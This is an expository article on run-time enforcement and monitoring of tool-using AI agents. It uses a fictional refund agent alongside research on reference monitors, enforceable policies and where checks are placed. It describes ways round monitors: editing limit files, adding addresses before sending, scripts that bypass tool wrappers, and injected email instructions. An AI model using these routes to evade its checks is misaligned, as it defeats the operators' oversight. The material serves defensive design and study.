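# Run-time enforcement, guaranteed correctness and certification in control architectures for AI

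## Three claims: a rule is enforced, a system is correct, a product is certified

Run-time enforcement is a technique from computer security. While a system runs, one component, the monitor, checks each action of another and blocks any that would break a written rule. Operating systems have long used it to keep one user's programs out of another user's files. Engineers now apply it to AI systems that act through software, for example by making payments, sending messages or changing files.

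Three claims about a control layer can sound alike. Enforcement means that the system cannot take an action that the written rule forbids. Correctness means that the system does what its specification or user requires, which involves more than avoiding forbidden actions. Certification means that a third party examined a product, process or organisation and stated that it met certain criteria at the time. None of these claims follows from the others without further assumptions, and a phrase like "provably safe agent" could refer to any of them.

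An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but notes that the field has not agreed on one. A tool is a function that the model can invoke, and a tool call gives the tool's name and arguments, for instance "issue refund, customer 4471, €80". The model only produces the text of the call. Ordinary software reads that text and carries out the call, and a check can be run before it does so.

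A wrong chat answer does little harm until someone acts on it, but a wrong tool call can move money before anyone checks it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 public agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The estimate uses downloads as a proxy for use, and most of these tools serve medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, which a person can often undo. However, Stein also reports that agents already in use have exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which cannot be undone.

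### A refund agent with five rules

Take an imaginary online shop that lets an agent handle refunds. The agent can read customer records, issue refunds, send messages and ask a supervisor for approval. The shop wants five things of it:

- R1: No refund above €200 goes out without approval.
- R2: Refunds come to no more than €5,000 a day.
- R3: After reading a customer record, the agent sends no message to an address that is not on file.
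- R4: The agent pays every valid claim within three days.
- R5: Only customers to whom the shop owes money get a refund.

A policy is the written rule, or set of rules, that fixes which actions the agent may take. The shop has loaded R1, R2 and R3 into a monitor, and these make up the policy that the monitor enforces. R4 and R5 stand only in the agent's instructions. (Whether a monitor could enforce them at all depends on the form of the rule.)

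A trace is the sequence of actions a system takes, which for this agent is the day's tool calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) models how a monitor checks a trace. The state *s* consists of the facts the policy depends on, and a function Δ gives the state that would follow from a given call. When the agent issues call *t* in state *s*, the monitor suspends the call, computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) and applies the policy to *s′*. If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the call, keeps the old state and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

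For R2, the state only needs to hold the day's running total. If €4,900 has already been paid, the monitor blocks a refund of €150, which would give *s′* = €5,050, but allows one of €100, which would give exactly €5,000. For R3, the state needs a flag for whether the agent has read a customer record, because a message that is harmless before the agent reads one is forbidden afterwards.

Here is one Tuesday.

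| Time | Tool call | Monitor | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Refund €80 for a damaged lamp | allows | €80 |
| 10:40 | Refund €320 for a cancelled order | blocks (R1) | €80 |
| 11:15 | The same refund, now with a supervisor's approval | allows | €400 |
| 14:05 | Refund €150 to M. Lind for a returned coat | allows | €550 |
| 14:06 | Message to the address in M. Lind's record | allows | €550 |
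| 16:30 | Message with customer details to an outside address | blocks (R3) | €550 |

The shop has two customers called M. Lind. One of them returned a coat, but the agent opened the other's record, paid that customer €150 and wrote to the address on file. R1, R2 and R3 held all day, because the payment was under €200, the day's total was far below €5,000 and the address was on file. The monitor made no mistake, but the payment broke R5 because the shop owed that customer nothing. R4 has not been broken yet, since the real claimant has waited less than a day. If the agent has marked the claim as settled, nobody will notice when the three days run out.

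### What the operator knows that evening

If the enforcement claim is true, the operator knows without checking a log that no large refund got past the supervisor, that the total stayed under the cap and that the 16:30 message was not sent. This is useful because it holds whatever made the agent attempt the message, whether confusion or an instruction that an attacker planted in a customer's email. However, the operator still doesn't know who received the refunds, and an agent that did no work at all would also satisfy R1, R2 and R3.

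*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written at a Chinese security company, specifies a check at the last moment when a system can still deny an action such as a bank transfer. Each transfer needs a single-use grant that covers one exact payment. In a test of a small reference version, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one payment in each of 100 trials. At the shop, a mechanism like this would stop one approval from paying out twice, but it would still have paid the wrong M. Lind if the request it received already named that customer. Wu and colleagues state that their scheme does not establish that the human's intent was correctly captured, that the evidence was true or that the outcome in the world was right.

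Adding more rules has limited benefit. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor at the boundary between an agent and everything outside it, argues that whether an action is authorised often depends on what somebody meant, which a monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will therefore either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. If the shop had lowered the limit in R1 to €100, the coat refund would have gone to a supervisor along with many honest refunds, and the supervisor might also have missed the second M. Lind.

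A guarantee of correctness would have covered the €150 if R5 was in the specification and "owes money" was defined in terms the system could look up. But an agent can meet its specification and still pay the wrong person, for example if the specification reads "refund only if the customer's record shows a return" and the warehouse has logged the coat under the wrong M. Lind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) distinguishes proof that execution stays within the formal contract from evidence that the states the contract allows are safe in the world. It also cites empirical studies of formally verified systems, which traced failures to the specifications and to interactions with unverified components. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent's important actions carry a cryptographic proof that they met a formal rule, but acknowledges that such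 a proof does not show that the rule reflects the safety, legal or ethical requirement behind it. Anyone who calls a system correct therefore has to say what it is correct with respect to. A proof can show that the system meets its written specification, but whether that specification captures what the shop wanted remains a matter of judgement.

Suppose the vendor of the monitor holds a certificate from the spring. The operator knows that somebody outside the company examined something against stated criteria and passed it. How much more they can conclude depends on the kind of certificate. If the examination covered the monitor's code, that is a reason to believe the code works. The operator still cannot tell from the certificate whether the shop had switched R3 on, whether Tuesday's software was the version examined, or whether the coat money reached the right person.

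Researchers also use "certify" for things other than issuing a third party's certificate. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism, without mentioning who does the checking. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), it means establishing a statistical lower bound on how often an agent satisfies its contract. The paper points out that enforcement and certification in this statistical sense do not imply each other. An agent under a perfectly enforced hard rule can still drift on its softer requirements, and a high certified rate is no evidence that the monitor blocked any particular action. Enforcement and a third party's certificate do not imply each other either.

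### The reference monitor

Enforcement helps the operator only if the monitor works correctly, and the standard account of what that requires comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried that a user with legitimate access could write a program to seize control of the operating system. The study reports an expert panel's solution, a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a matrix with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and a privilege such as "read" or "write" in each cell. For the shop, the agent is at the side, and the payment system, the mail server and the customer database are along the top. R2 and R3 do not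 fit into a fixed table because whether an action is allowed depends on what the agent did earlier, so the shop's monitor also needs to keep state.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. First, it must be tamper-proof. If the shop keeps its limits in a configuration file and the agent has a tool for editing files, the agent can change €200 to €20,000 in one call. Second, the mechanism must run on every reference. Anderson argued that if some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. A script in the finance department with its own key to the payment system would be such a program if the agent could start it. Third, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

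An AI model is poorly suited to enforcing rules. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, argues that a model meets none of the three requirements for the role: text that the model reads can override its instructions, the model does not work reliably as a gate, and nobody can audit billions of parameters as they would a small program. Writing the rules into the model's prompt does not help, according to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), because the rules and the untrusted data arrive in the same input, so the data can override the rules however carefully they are worded. The Next Web piece treats a small engine outside the model as always invoked, more or less by construction, but *Ring-0 by Default* takes the safer view that being outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because the check must still cover every path.

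### What the operator has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The monitor is only one of them, and the rest differ from rule to rule. R2 depends on the stored running total and on the clock that decides when a day ends. R1 depends on the approval service and on the login that distinguishes a supervisor from an impostor. Anderson's panel likewise assumed that users had proved their identity, that the hardware worked and that guards and locks protected the machine. R3 depends on the address field in the customer database. If the agent may edit customer records, it can add the outside address at 16:29 and send the message at 16:30 without violating R3.

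In a good design, the AI model is outside the trusted computing base for R1, R2 and R3, so these rules hold even if the model is mistaken or influenced by an attacker. Enforcement is appealing mostly because people don't have to trust the part they understand least. For R5, however, the model is part of the trusted computing base, because in the shop's setup only the model decides which M. Lind is owed money.

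### Why enforcement needs evidence from the start

Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small differs in kind from the other two, because a monitor could be tamper-proof and run on every action without anybody being able to know it. Anderson wanted people to be able to establish that the mechanism works in all cases, and wrote that without this there is "no basis for certifying a system". He used "certify" loosely, to mean being convinced that a system is secure. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of GCOS ran with that check suspended, even while it was working on a user's behalf. Even if GCOS itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and attackers in several exercises had already broken in.

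Anderson observed that if a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, the system's security remains unknown. The panel asked for a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the design, and it saw little chance of adding security to a system built without it. The shop's builders face the same choice early on. They can put every limit into one short program in front of the payment system, which somebody can read in an afternoon. If they scatter the limits through the order-handling code instead, the rules may hold equally well on most days, but nobody will be able to show that they do.

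*Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system whose kernel checks the tool calls of AI agents. Its first version claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through the check. Its author later built a test that listed the paths one by one and found 59, of which 43 passed through the check. The author withdrew the claim for all paths, kept it for the two groups where the measurements supported it, and disclosed six unchecked paths among the system calls, the requests that a program makes directly to the operating system.

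## Deciding whether a rule can be enforced while the system runs

The shop's monitor enforces R1, R2 and R3, but it cannot enforce R4 (pay valid claims within three days) or R5 (refund only where money is owed) as they stand, however well it is programmed. A monitor has limited information and limited control, and some rules need more of one or the other. Schneider derived the basic limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

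### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

Schneider considers mechanisms that follow a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and operating system security kernels work this way. Compilers and theorem provers do not, because they analyse the program's text and can draw conclusions about everything it might do, whereas a monitor can use only the steps taken so far and the one about to happen.

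He defines a policy broadly, as any test on the set *S* of all executions that a system can produce. An execution is a trace, which may be infinite because a server can run indefinitely. *P*(*S*) means that the system satisfies the policy, and *p*(*s*) is the test that the monitor applies to a single execution *s*.

The monitor only ever deals with one execution, the one that is happening. The policy therefore has to break down into a separate test of each execution:

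*P*(*S*) holds exactly when *p*(*s*) holds for every *s* in *S*.

The monitor also has no access to the future. Suppose a trace *t* fails the test but some continuation of it would pass. The monitor cannot let *t* happen and hope for the continuation, because the program might stop right there. It has to forbid *t*, and that rules out everything that begins with *t*:

If *p*(*t*) fails for a finite trace *t*, then *p*(*tu*) fails for every continuation *u*.

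Finally, a monitor that rejects an execution has to do so at some moment, after finitely many steps. With *s*ᵢ for the first *i* steps of *s*:

If *p*(*s*) fails, then *p*(*s*ᵢ) fails for some *i*.

If an execution *s* breaks the policy, some finite opening *s*ᵢ already breaks it, and so does every execution that begins with *s*ᵢ. The policy is therefore a safety property, which means that every violation shows at some finite point in the trace and nothing that follows can undo it. If a rule is not a safety property, no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule. The converse is false, as Schneider pointed out, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor, usually for reasons of timing.

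### A monitor with two states

Schneider's standard example is a rule that forbids downloaded code from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, so it has two states. It starts in "no file read".

| State | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | go to "file read" | stay | stay |
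| File read | stay | no move: halt the program | stay |

Schneider calls such a machine a security automaton. Like the shop's monitor, it keeps a state and receives each step just before it happens, but it halts the program if the table has no move for that step. Every safety property has such an automaton, though some need infinitely many states.

R3 has the same structure, except that only messages to addresses not on file have no transition. R2 would need a separate state for every possible daily total, but a running total can replace those states. Both rules fit Schneider's expectation that real policies would need only modest storage.

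The harder part is deciding what counts as a "send". Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the definition must include them all. Suppose the shop's refund tool has a note field that the bank prints on the recipient's statement. Then a refund is also a message, and an automaton for R3 that ignores the field enforces a weaker rule than the shop thinks.

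Several automata of this kind can run side by side, and if each can stop a step on its own, together they enforce all of their rules. The shop can therefore write R1, R2 and R3 as three short programs and check each one separately.

### Access control, information flow and availability

Schneider applies his result to three familiar kinds of policy. Access control is enforceable because a violation is a finite trace that ends with someone attempting an operation they have no right to perform. R1 is an access control rule.

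Checking one trace at a time cannot enforce an information-flow policy, which limits what an observer can infer about secret data. An example is "messages reveal nothing about whether a customer has complained before". Suppose the agent writes "your refund takes five days" to customers who have complained and "three days" to everyone else. Each message is harmless by itself. The leak is the difference between what the agent wrote and what it would have written to a customer with another history, and a trace records only what it wrote.

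Blocking can create such a leak. Schneider notes that a set of executions may satisfy an information-flow policy while a subset of it does not. If the agent chose "three days" or "five days" at random for every customer, the phrase would reveal nothing. If a monitor then blocked "three days" for customers with complaints, the phrase "three days" would reveal that a customer had none. This cannot happen with a safety property, because ruling out executions never causes a violation.

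*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the limit to AI agents. It argues that their guardrails are execution monitors and so cannot enforce rules about purpose that relate several executions. A monitor can still enforce some rules that span several runs. For example, if the shop runs three copies of its agent, the €5,000 cap covers all three, and one monitor in front of the payment system can enforce it by merging their calls into a single trace and keeping a single total. Merging does not help with information-flow policies, because the executions they compare include some that never took place.

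Availability fails for a different reason, at least in its unlimited form, "nobody waits forever". However long a customer has waited, the next step could still be the payment, so every finite trace can be extended into one that complies. Computer scientists call a rule with this feature a liveness property. "The agent eventually pays every valid claim" is another example. Schneider describes a seller who has taken a customer's money. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. R4 adds a deadline for payment. It is a safety property, because the violation is final once the third day has passed without payment, but a monitor still cannot enforce it.

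### No monitor stops the clock

Schneider saw that his monitors cannot enforce deadlines measured in seconds. They work by stopping the program from taking further steps, but the passage of time is itself a step, and a monitor cannot stop it. A monitor can enforce a limit on the number of program steps, because it can halt the program before it reaches the limit.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can see but not stop. A clock tick is only observable, and most monitors can also only observe an administrator's decision to give a user a new role. Two policies show the effect of this distinction. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure, and the other requires a delivery within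 three time units of each request. Both are safety properties that depend on the clock.

For the login policy, the monitor records the failure, counts ticks and blocks every login until enough ticks have passed (more than three in the formal version). The monitor does not have to prevent the failure or the ticks, because only a login can complete a violation, and logins are controllable.

Under the delivery policy, the trace *request, tick, tick, tick* still complies because a delivery could come next, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. If a fourth tick comes instead, it breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot block it because it must accept every tick. Halting the program would not help either, because the delivery would still not happen.

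Basin and colleagues use this pair to define safety more precisely. Under their definition, every violation must have a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant and that does not end in an action the monitor can only observe. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property in this sense, an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is a prefix of some compliant trace, and the empty trace complies. These conditions are necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's were only necessary.

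Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable if a finite-state machine can express the rule. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so the algorithm may take very long on large inputs. For rules with time limits written in a temporal logic, the problem is harder (EXPSPACE-complete), and for rules that need an unbounded stack, no algorithm can decide every case. If a rule from the first two groups is enforceable, their method also produces the monitor.

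At the shop, the distinction affects how R2 should be worded. The clock can't break the rule, because midnight only resets the total. But suppose that staff also issue refunds at a till, which reports them to the monitor afterwards. A staff refund can then push the day's total past €5,000, and the monitor can only record it. The monitor therefore can't enforce "Refunds come to no more than €5,000 a day", but it can enforce "The agent issues no refund that would take the day's total above €5,000", because only a call from the agent can break that version.

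### Soundness, transparency and monitors that edit

A monitor is sound for a rule if it lets no violation through. It is transparent if it does not interfere with compliant traces. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks every call is sound for R1, R2 and R3. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call enforcement without transparency "conservative". A vendor who says that a product enforces a rule should therefore say whether both properties hold.

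Schneider's monitors can only halt the program, whereas the shop's monitor blocks a call and lets the agent continue. Ligatti and his co-authors studied monitors with a range of powers. A truncation automaton halts the program, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three.

A more powerful monitor often cannot enforce more rules. Suppose the monitor must work in lockstep, passing on each action of a compliant trace before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that all four kinds of automaton then enforce exactly the safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some forbidden opening has a compliant continuation. The monitor has to alter that opening in case the trace ends there, but if the continuation follows,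 the monitor has already altered a compliant trace.

An edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties because it is allowed to delay actions. In one example, a market requires that whoever takes *n* apples also pays for *n* apples. This is not a safety property, because a buyer who takes the apples first can repair the violation by paying later. The edit automaton holds back the taking, lets the buyer believe that it went through, and releases both actions together when the payment comes. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

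Which properties an edit automaton can enforce depends on whether executions end. For finite executions, the 2003 report shows that it can enforce any property, provided that an algorithm can check the property and the empty trace complies. For executions that may run forever, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove the same for infinite renewal properties in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). A rule is of this kind if an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. The monitor releases its stored actions each time the trace reaches a compliant point, so a compliant trace gets through completely. One such rule is "Whoever does anything must eventually run an audit". The rule "Whoever opens a resource must eventually close it" is not of this kind if there are two or more resources, because a program can eventually close each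 resource it opens but always open another first, so that they are never all closed at once.

All of this assumes that the monitor can pretend to carry out an action while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues themselves point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, inspect what the program does with it and then decide not to have sent the email. AI agents normally raise this problem, because the model usually needs the result of one tool call, such as a search result or a transaction number, before it can produce the next. A monitor that holds the call back has no true result to return. Most agent monitors therefore work close to lockstep, where editing actions does not let them enforce anything beyond safety properties.

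Ray's preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) finds the same limit for tool-using agents. His example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must decide before an irreversible payment cannot. If the gate allows the payment, it cannot be undone, and if the gate blocks it, that interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the gate replace one call with another does not make any more rules enforceable.

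Whether a rule can be enforced depends on what control the monitor has over each action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four groups: those a monitor can both insert and suppress, those it can only insert, those it can only suppress, and those it can only observe. In the paper's examples, a monitor can insert a delay before a request, and it can suppress an email but not insert one. At the shop, the monitor can likewise suppress a refund but not issue one, unless it has its own access to the payment system. It can easily insert a note to a supervisor, but it can only observe a customer's claim.

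### The answer has to be computable

A monitor must also know whether *p*(*t*) holds before it allows each action, so some algorithm must be able to compute *p*(*t*) for every finite trace *t*. Schneider left this requirement implicit, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), credit Mahesh Viswanathan with stating it and explain why it matters. Suppose a monitor can read the program's text. The text determines from the first step whether the program will eventually halt, so "the program must halt" would look enforceable on Schneider's three conditions alone, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

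Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor may fail to enforce a rule. If it cannot observe the relevant events, no other mechanism with the same information will succeed. If it has the information but lacks the computing power to use it, a different mechanism might succeed.

Suppose the shop's agent can run scripts, and the rule is "start no script that would ever delete the order archive". Even if the monitor can read the whole script, it cannot always tell whether the script would delete the archive, for the same reason that nobody can certify an arbitrary tool in advance. The monitor could instead enforce the rule "never delete the archive" by blocking a running script when it is about to do so, provided the deletion passes through the monitor. This protects the archive equally well and requires no prediction.

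### Four questions to ask of a rule

Ligatti and colleagues list four reasons their theorems may not apply in practice: the policy does not concern single executions, the monitor cannot manipulate an action, the monitor cannot observe an action, or the program corrupts the monitor. Protecting the monitor from the program depends on how the system is built. Someone can test a rule on paper by checking for the other three problems and applying Schneider's condition about finite points.

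1. Is the rule about single traces?
2. Does every violation show at a finite point, beyond repair?
3. Can the monitor observe what it needs, and work out the answer, before the action takes effect?
4. Can the monitor prevent the step that completes the violation?

| Rule | Single traces? | Finite point? | Observable? | Preventable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: approval above €200 | yes | yes, at the refund | yes, if approvals reach the monitor directly | yes |
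| R2: €5,000 a day | yes | yes, at the refund | yes, with a total and a trusted clock | yes, for the agent's refunds |
| R3: no message to unknown addresses | yes | yes, at the message | yes, if the agent cannot edit the addresses | yes |
| R4: valid claims paid in three days | yes | yes, when the third day ends | partly | **no** |
| R5: refunds only where money is owed | yes | yes, at the refund | **no**, without a record of debts | yes |

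R4 fails on control because the violation happens when the third day ends, and the monitor cannot stop the day from ending, just as it could not stop the fourth tick that broke the delivery policy. R4 is also weak on observation, because the monitor can detect that a claim has arrived but not whether it is valid.

R5 has the opposite problem. The monitor could easily block the refund, since every refund is a tool call, but nothing in the call shows whether the shop owes the money. R1 avoids this problem because an approval is an event that the approval service can report, whereas a debt depends on what happened to a parcel. R5 becomes enforceable if the monitor can consult a trustworthy record of debts, and how trustworthy the record is depends largely on who can write to it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that policies which draw on more of the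 trace can discriminate better, but then depend on content that an attacker can write. A claim form that the customer fills in is such content, while a warehouse scan is less exposed.

Another option is to let a second AI model judge whether money is owed. Ray treats this as a change in the kind of guarantee. His example is a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, where only a fallible judge can assess whether the meaning of a text makes it personal data. The gate then enforces the rule relative to the judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. For a single decision, he shows that there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked calls, and that no rule or combination of judges working from the same information can beat it. Better information might allow a better trade-off. For example, a judge that reads only the email from M. Lind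 cannot determine which M. Lind returned the coat.

### Replacing a rule with a stricter one

If a stricter rule implies the rule the shop wants, a monitor that enforces the stricter one also enforces the other. Schneider points this out, and adds that the stricter rule may forbid acceptable executions. A monitor that blocks acceptable executions, or in the extreme case all executions, is still sound with respect to the original rule but no longer transparent.

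R3 is meant to keep one customer's data from reaching anyone else, which is an information-flow policy. R3 does not guarantee this, because it lets the agent send one M. Lind's details to the other M. Lind, whose address is also on file. It also blocks a harmless question to a courier whose address is not on file. Schneider's two-state rule, which forbids any message after the agent reads a record, would prevent leaks through messages, but it would also stop every refund confirmation. As a compromise, the shop could require that after opening a record, the agent write only to that customer and start the next case with an empty memory. The agent could not then handle a claim that involves two customers, such as a gift.

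The shop could also keep the data away from the agent. Hamlen and colleagues describe a system that must hide the existence of a secret file from the programs running on it. No monitor can enforce this policy, because enforcing it would require comparing how a program behaves with and without the file. But a mechanism can enforce it by rewriting each program so that directory listings omit the file, and a program that would have ignored the file behaves as before. If the shop's lookup tool leaves out phone numbers, the agent cannot pass on a number it never received, though it also cannot check one for a customer who asks.

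Blocking actions does almost nothing to enforce R4. It can guarantee that no claim goes unpaid for three days only by stopping the shop from accepting claims, which would require control over the claims form and defeat the form's purpose. The shop could forbid the agent to do any other work while a claim is more than two days old. A monitor can enforce that, but the agent could comply by doing nothing, like Schneider's seller, and one difficult claim would hold up all the rest. It is better for the monitor to insert an action, passing any claim still open after 48 hours to a member of staff. This guarantees that a person receives the claim in time, as long as the monitor is running, but not that anybody pays it. It also takes staff time, some of it spent on claims that the agent would have paid on the third day.

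A better substitute for R5 is a rule that the agent may issue a refund only against a return that the warehouse has scanned, only to the card that paid for the order, only once and never for more than the price. Any refund that follows this rule also satisfies R5, provided the warehouse's records are right. On Tuesday the rule would have stopped the €150 refund, because the M. Lind whom the agent paid had returned nothing. It would also have stopped the €320 refund for the cancelled order, which never left the warehouse, and the €80 refund for the lamp if the customer had thrown the pieces away. The shop would then have prevented one wrong payment and sent two legitimate ones to a member of staff. If the monitor also accepted entries in the shop's cancellation log, the €320 refund would go through. A person would still have to review the lamp refund, because the only evidence that the lamp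 arrived broken is a photograph from the customer.

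## Placing the check so that every action passes through it

Anderson's second requirement, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect. Whether the shop meets this requirement depends on where it puts the monitor.

Suppose the refund agent can also write and run scripts, as coding agents do. It can then pay a customer either by calling the refund tool or by running a script that contacts the payment system directly. The shop could put the refund check in the model's instructions, a wrapper around the refund tool, a gateway for outgoing requests, the operating system of the agent's machine, or the payment system.

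### Why a model cannot be its own monitor

Writing R1 into the instructions takes almost no effort, and the model can apply it to the whole conversation, including the customer's complaint. Developers put many rules there. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for AI agents and found 1,361 rules. About 17% concerned only how the agent reasons or writes, such as explaining itself before making changes. No file or network operation shows whether an agent has followed such a rule. But 607 rules, about 45%, concerned commands, file access or network connections, which software outside the model can check. Most of the rest concerned the contents of files.

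Leaving a rule to the model exposes the system to the confused deputy problem, a term from 1988. The Next Web explains a confused deputy as a trusted program that an untrusted caller tricks into misusing its authority. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, says the confusion arises when a program does not separate its authority to act from the choice of what to act on. At the shop, a customer has no power over the payment system, but the agent does, and it reads the customer's email. If the agent takes a sentence in the email for an instruction, the customer is directing the shop's authority. Asking the model to check its own call first adds little protection, because it has read the same email.

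Tallam's remedy is to narrow the agent's authority. Each party that delegates a task may pass on only powers it holds itself, so the agent can use only powers that everyone in the chain has. Tallam's claim that this rules out the confused deputy by construction seems too strong. *Kairos* describes a manipulated agent as a confused deputy that stays within the authority it was given and still violates the intent of its task. If the shop lets the agent refund any customer up to €200, an email can still get the agent to send €200 to somebody who is owed nothing. Limiting the authority to the one customer whose claim is open would at least prevent refunds to anyone else.

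### Tool wrappers and gateways

A wrapper is code that runs on each tool call before the tool does. It receives the customer number and the amount as labelled arguments, so it can check R1 by making one comparison and looking at the approval. Nothing in an email can change the result. But the wrapper does not run when a script contacts the payment system directly.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much this omission matters for coding agents. They took 38 rules from 15 projects and had an AI agent produce five traces for each, 190 in all. Two of the five complied with the rule, and the other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through an auxiliary file behind a harmless-looking command. They tested three checks on tool calls: a language model that judged each call, pattern matching like that used in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and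 FIDES, which tracks how data flows between tools. All three performed about as well as the operating-system monitor on direct violations, but they almost never dealt with the ones behind a harmless-looking command. The language model reached the right outcome in 48.4% of traces and the pattern matcher in 45.3%. Better judgement hardly helped, because the action that broke the rule often never reached the check.

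A check at this level can be very strict about the calls it covers. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a program in advance, so that text in an email cannot change which tools run. *Kairos* reports a comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in what an agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases with CaMeL and in 47.0% with no defence. However, the agent completed only 38.0% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 82.7% with no defence. Tallam cites a much smaller drop with CaMeL, from 84% of tasks to 77%. Nobody was available to approve blocked calls in the *Kairos* comparison, which may explain part of the gap.

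A gateway, or proxy, stands between the agent's machine and other systems. One gateway can check all three copies of the shop's agent and every script they run, if the network has no other way out. Most requests are encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt them to read an amount or an address, which exposes customer data inside the gateway. The proxy that *Kairos* describes does this and adds about 1.15 milliseconds per request. A gateway does not check changes on the machine itself, such as an edit to a local file of the known addresses that R3 relies on.

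### The operating system

Every program must go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A check at this level therefore covers the script as well as the tool. ActPlane, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, uses eBPF. This Linux facility runs small added programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, when chosen events occur. ActPlane attaches labels to processes and files. For example, a process that reads a file of passwords acquires a label, which spreads to the processes and files it later influences. A rule can then block network connections by any process that carries the label.

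Such rules need exact commands and paths, which most of the rules in the instruction files do not give. A kernel cannot enforce "Run the tests before committing" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests. ActPlane has an AI agent translate the instructions into exact rules, and the kernel enforces this translation, which may be wrong. The working agent cannot alter rules loaded before it starts, and the rules it adds later can only tighten them.

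On the 190 traces, ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while the three checks on tool calls detected 34–40%. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant traces, 17 of them because the translated rule was too broad. After the translator revised its rules once, using the 28 violations that had bad outcomes, 26 of those had correct outcomes. This is only weak evidence that the revised rules would work on new cases, because they were tested on the same traces that guided the revision.

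A detection counted as a success only if the agent then complied. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received an explanation, but after only 31.4% when it received a bare refusal. A language model judged these outcomes, and the researchers reviewed a sample of its judgments. The monitor slowed a replay of recorded agent work by 1.9% and the compilation of a Linux kernel by up to 8.4%.

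Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. In the 28 it missed, the harm lay in the wording of a message, the contents of a file, or a change inside a separate service, such as a database, where the monitor had no hook.

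The kernel could not read the content it would need to enforce R1 either. A refund is ordinarily an encrypted connection to the payment provider, so the kernel cannot distinguish €80 from €320. However, it can refuse that connection to every program except the refund wrapper, which checks the amount, so a script cannot bypass the check. *Kairos* likewise treats checks on tools and checks at the system boundary as complementary, because tool checks have more information about what an action means and boundary checks cover more routes.

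### The resource itself

The payment system can refuse every request that lacks a valid credential. Every refund has to go through that system, so the check covers even routes that nobody at the shop has thought of. Wu and colleagues specify single-use grants for this kind of check, and a stricter system could also require cryptographic evidence of which software sent the request.

The payment system has the amount and the running total, so it could enforce R1 and R2 if it can verify approvals. It has no information about which customer records the agent has read, and it handles no messages, so R3 needs a check elsewhere. The protection also fails if the agent can read a more powerful credential, such as the finance department's key. Tallam proposes short-lived credentials that grant only the powers one action needs. Many existing connections give an agent far more access than its task requires,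 such as a whole mailbox when the task concerns one thread of messages.

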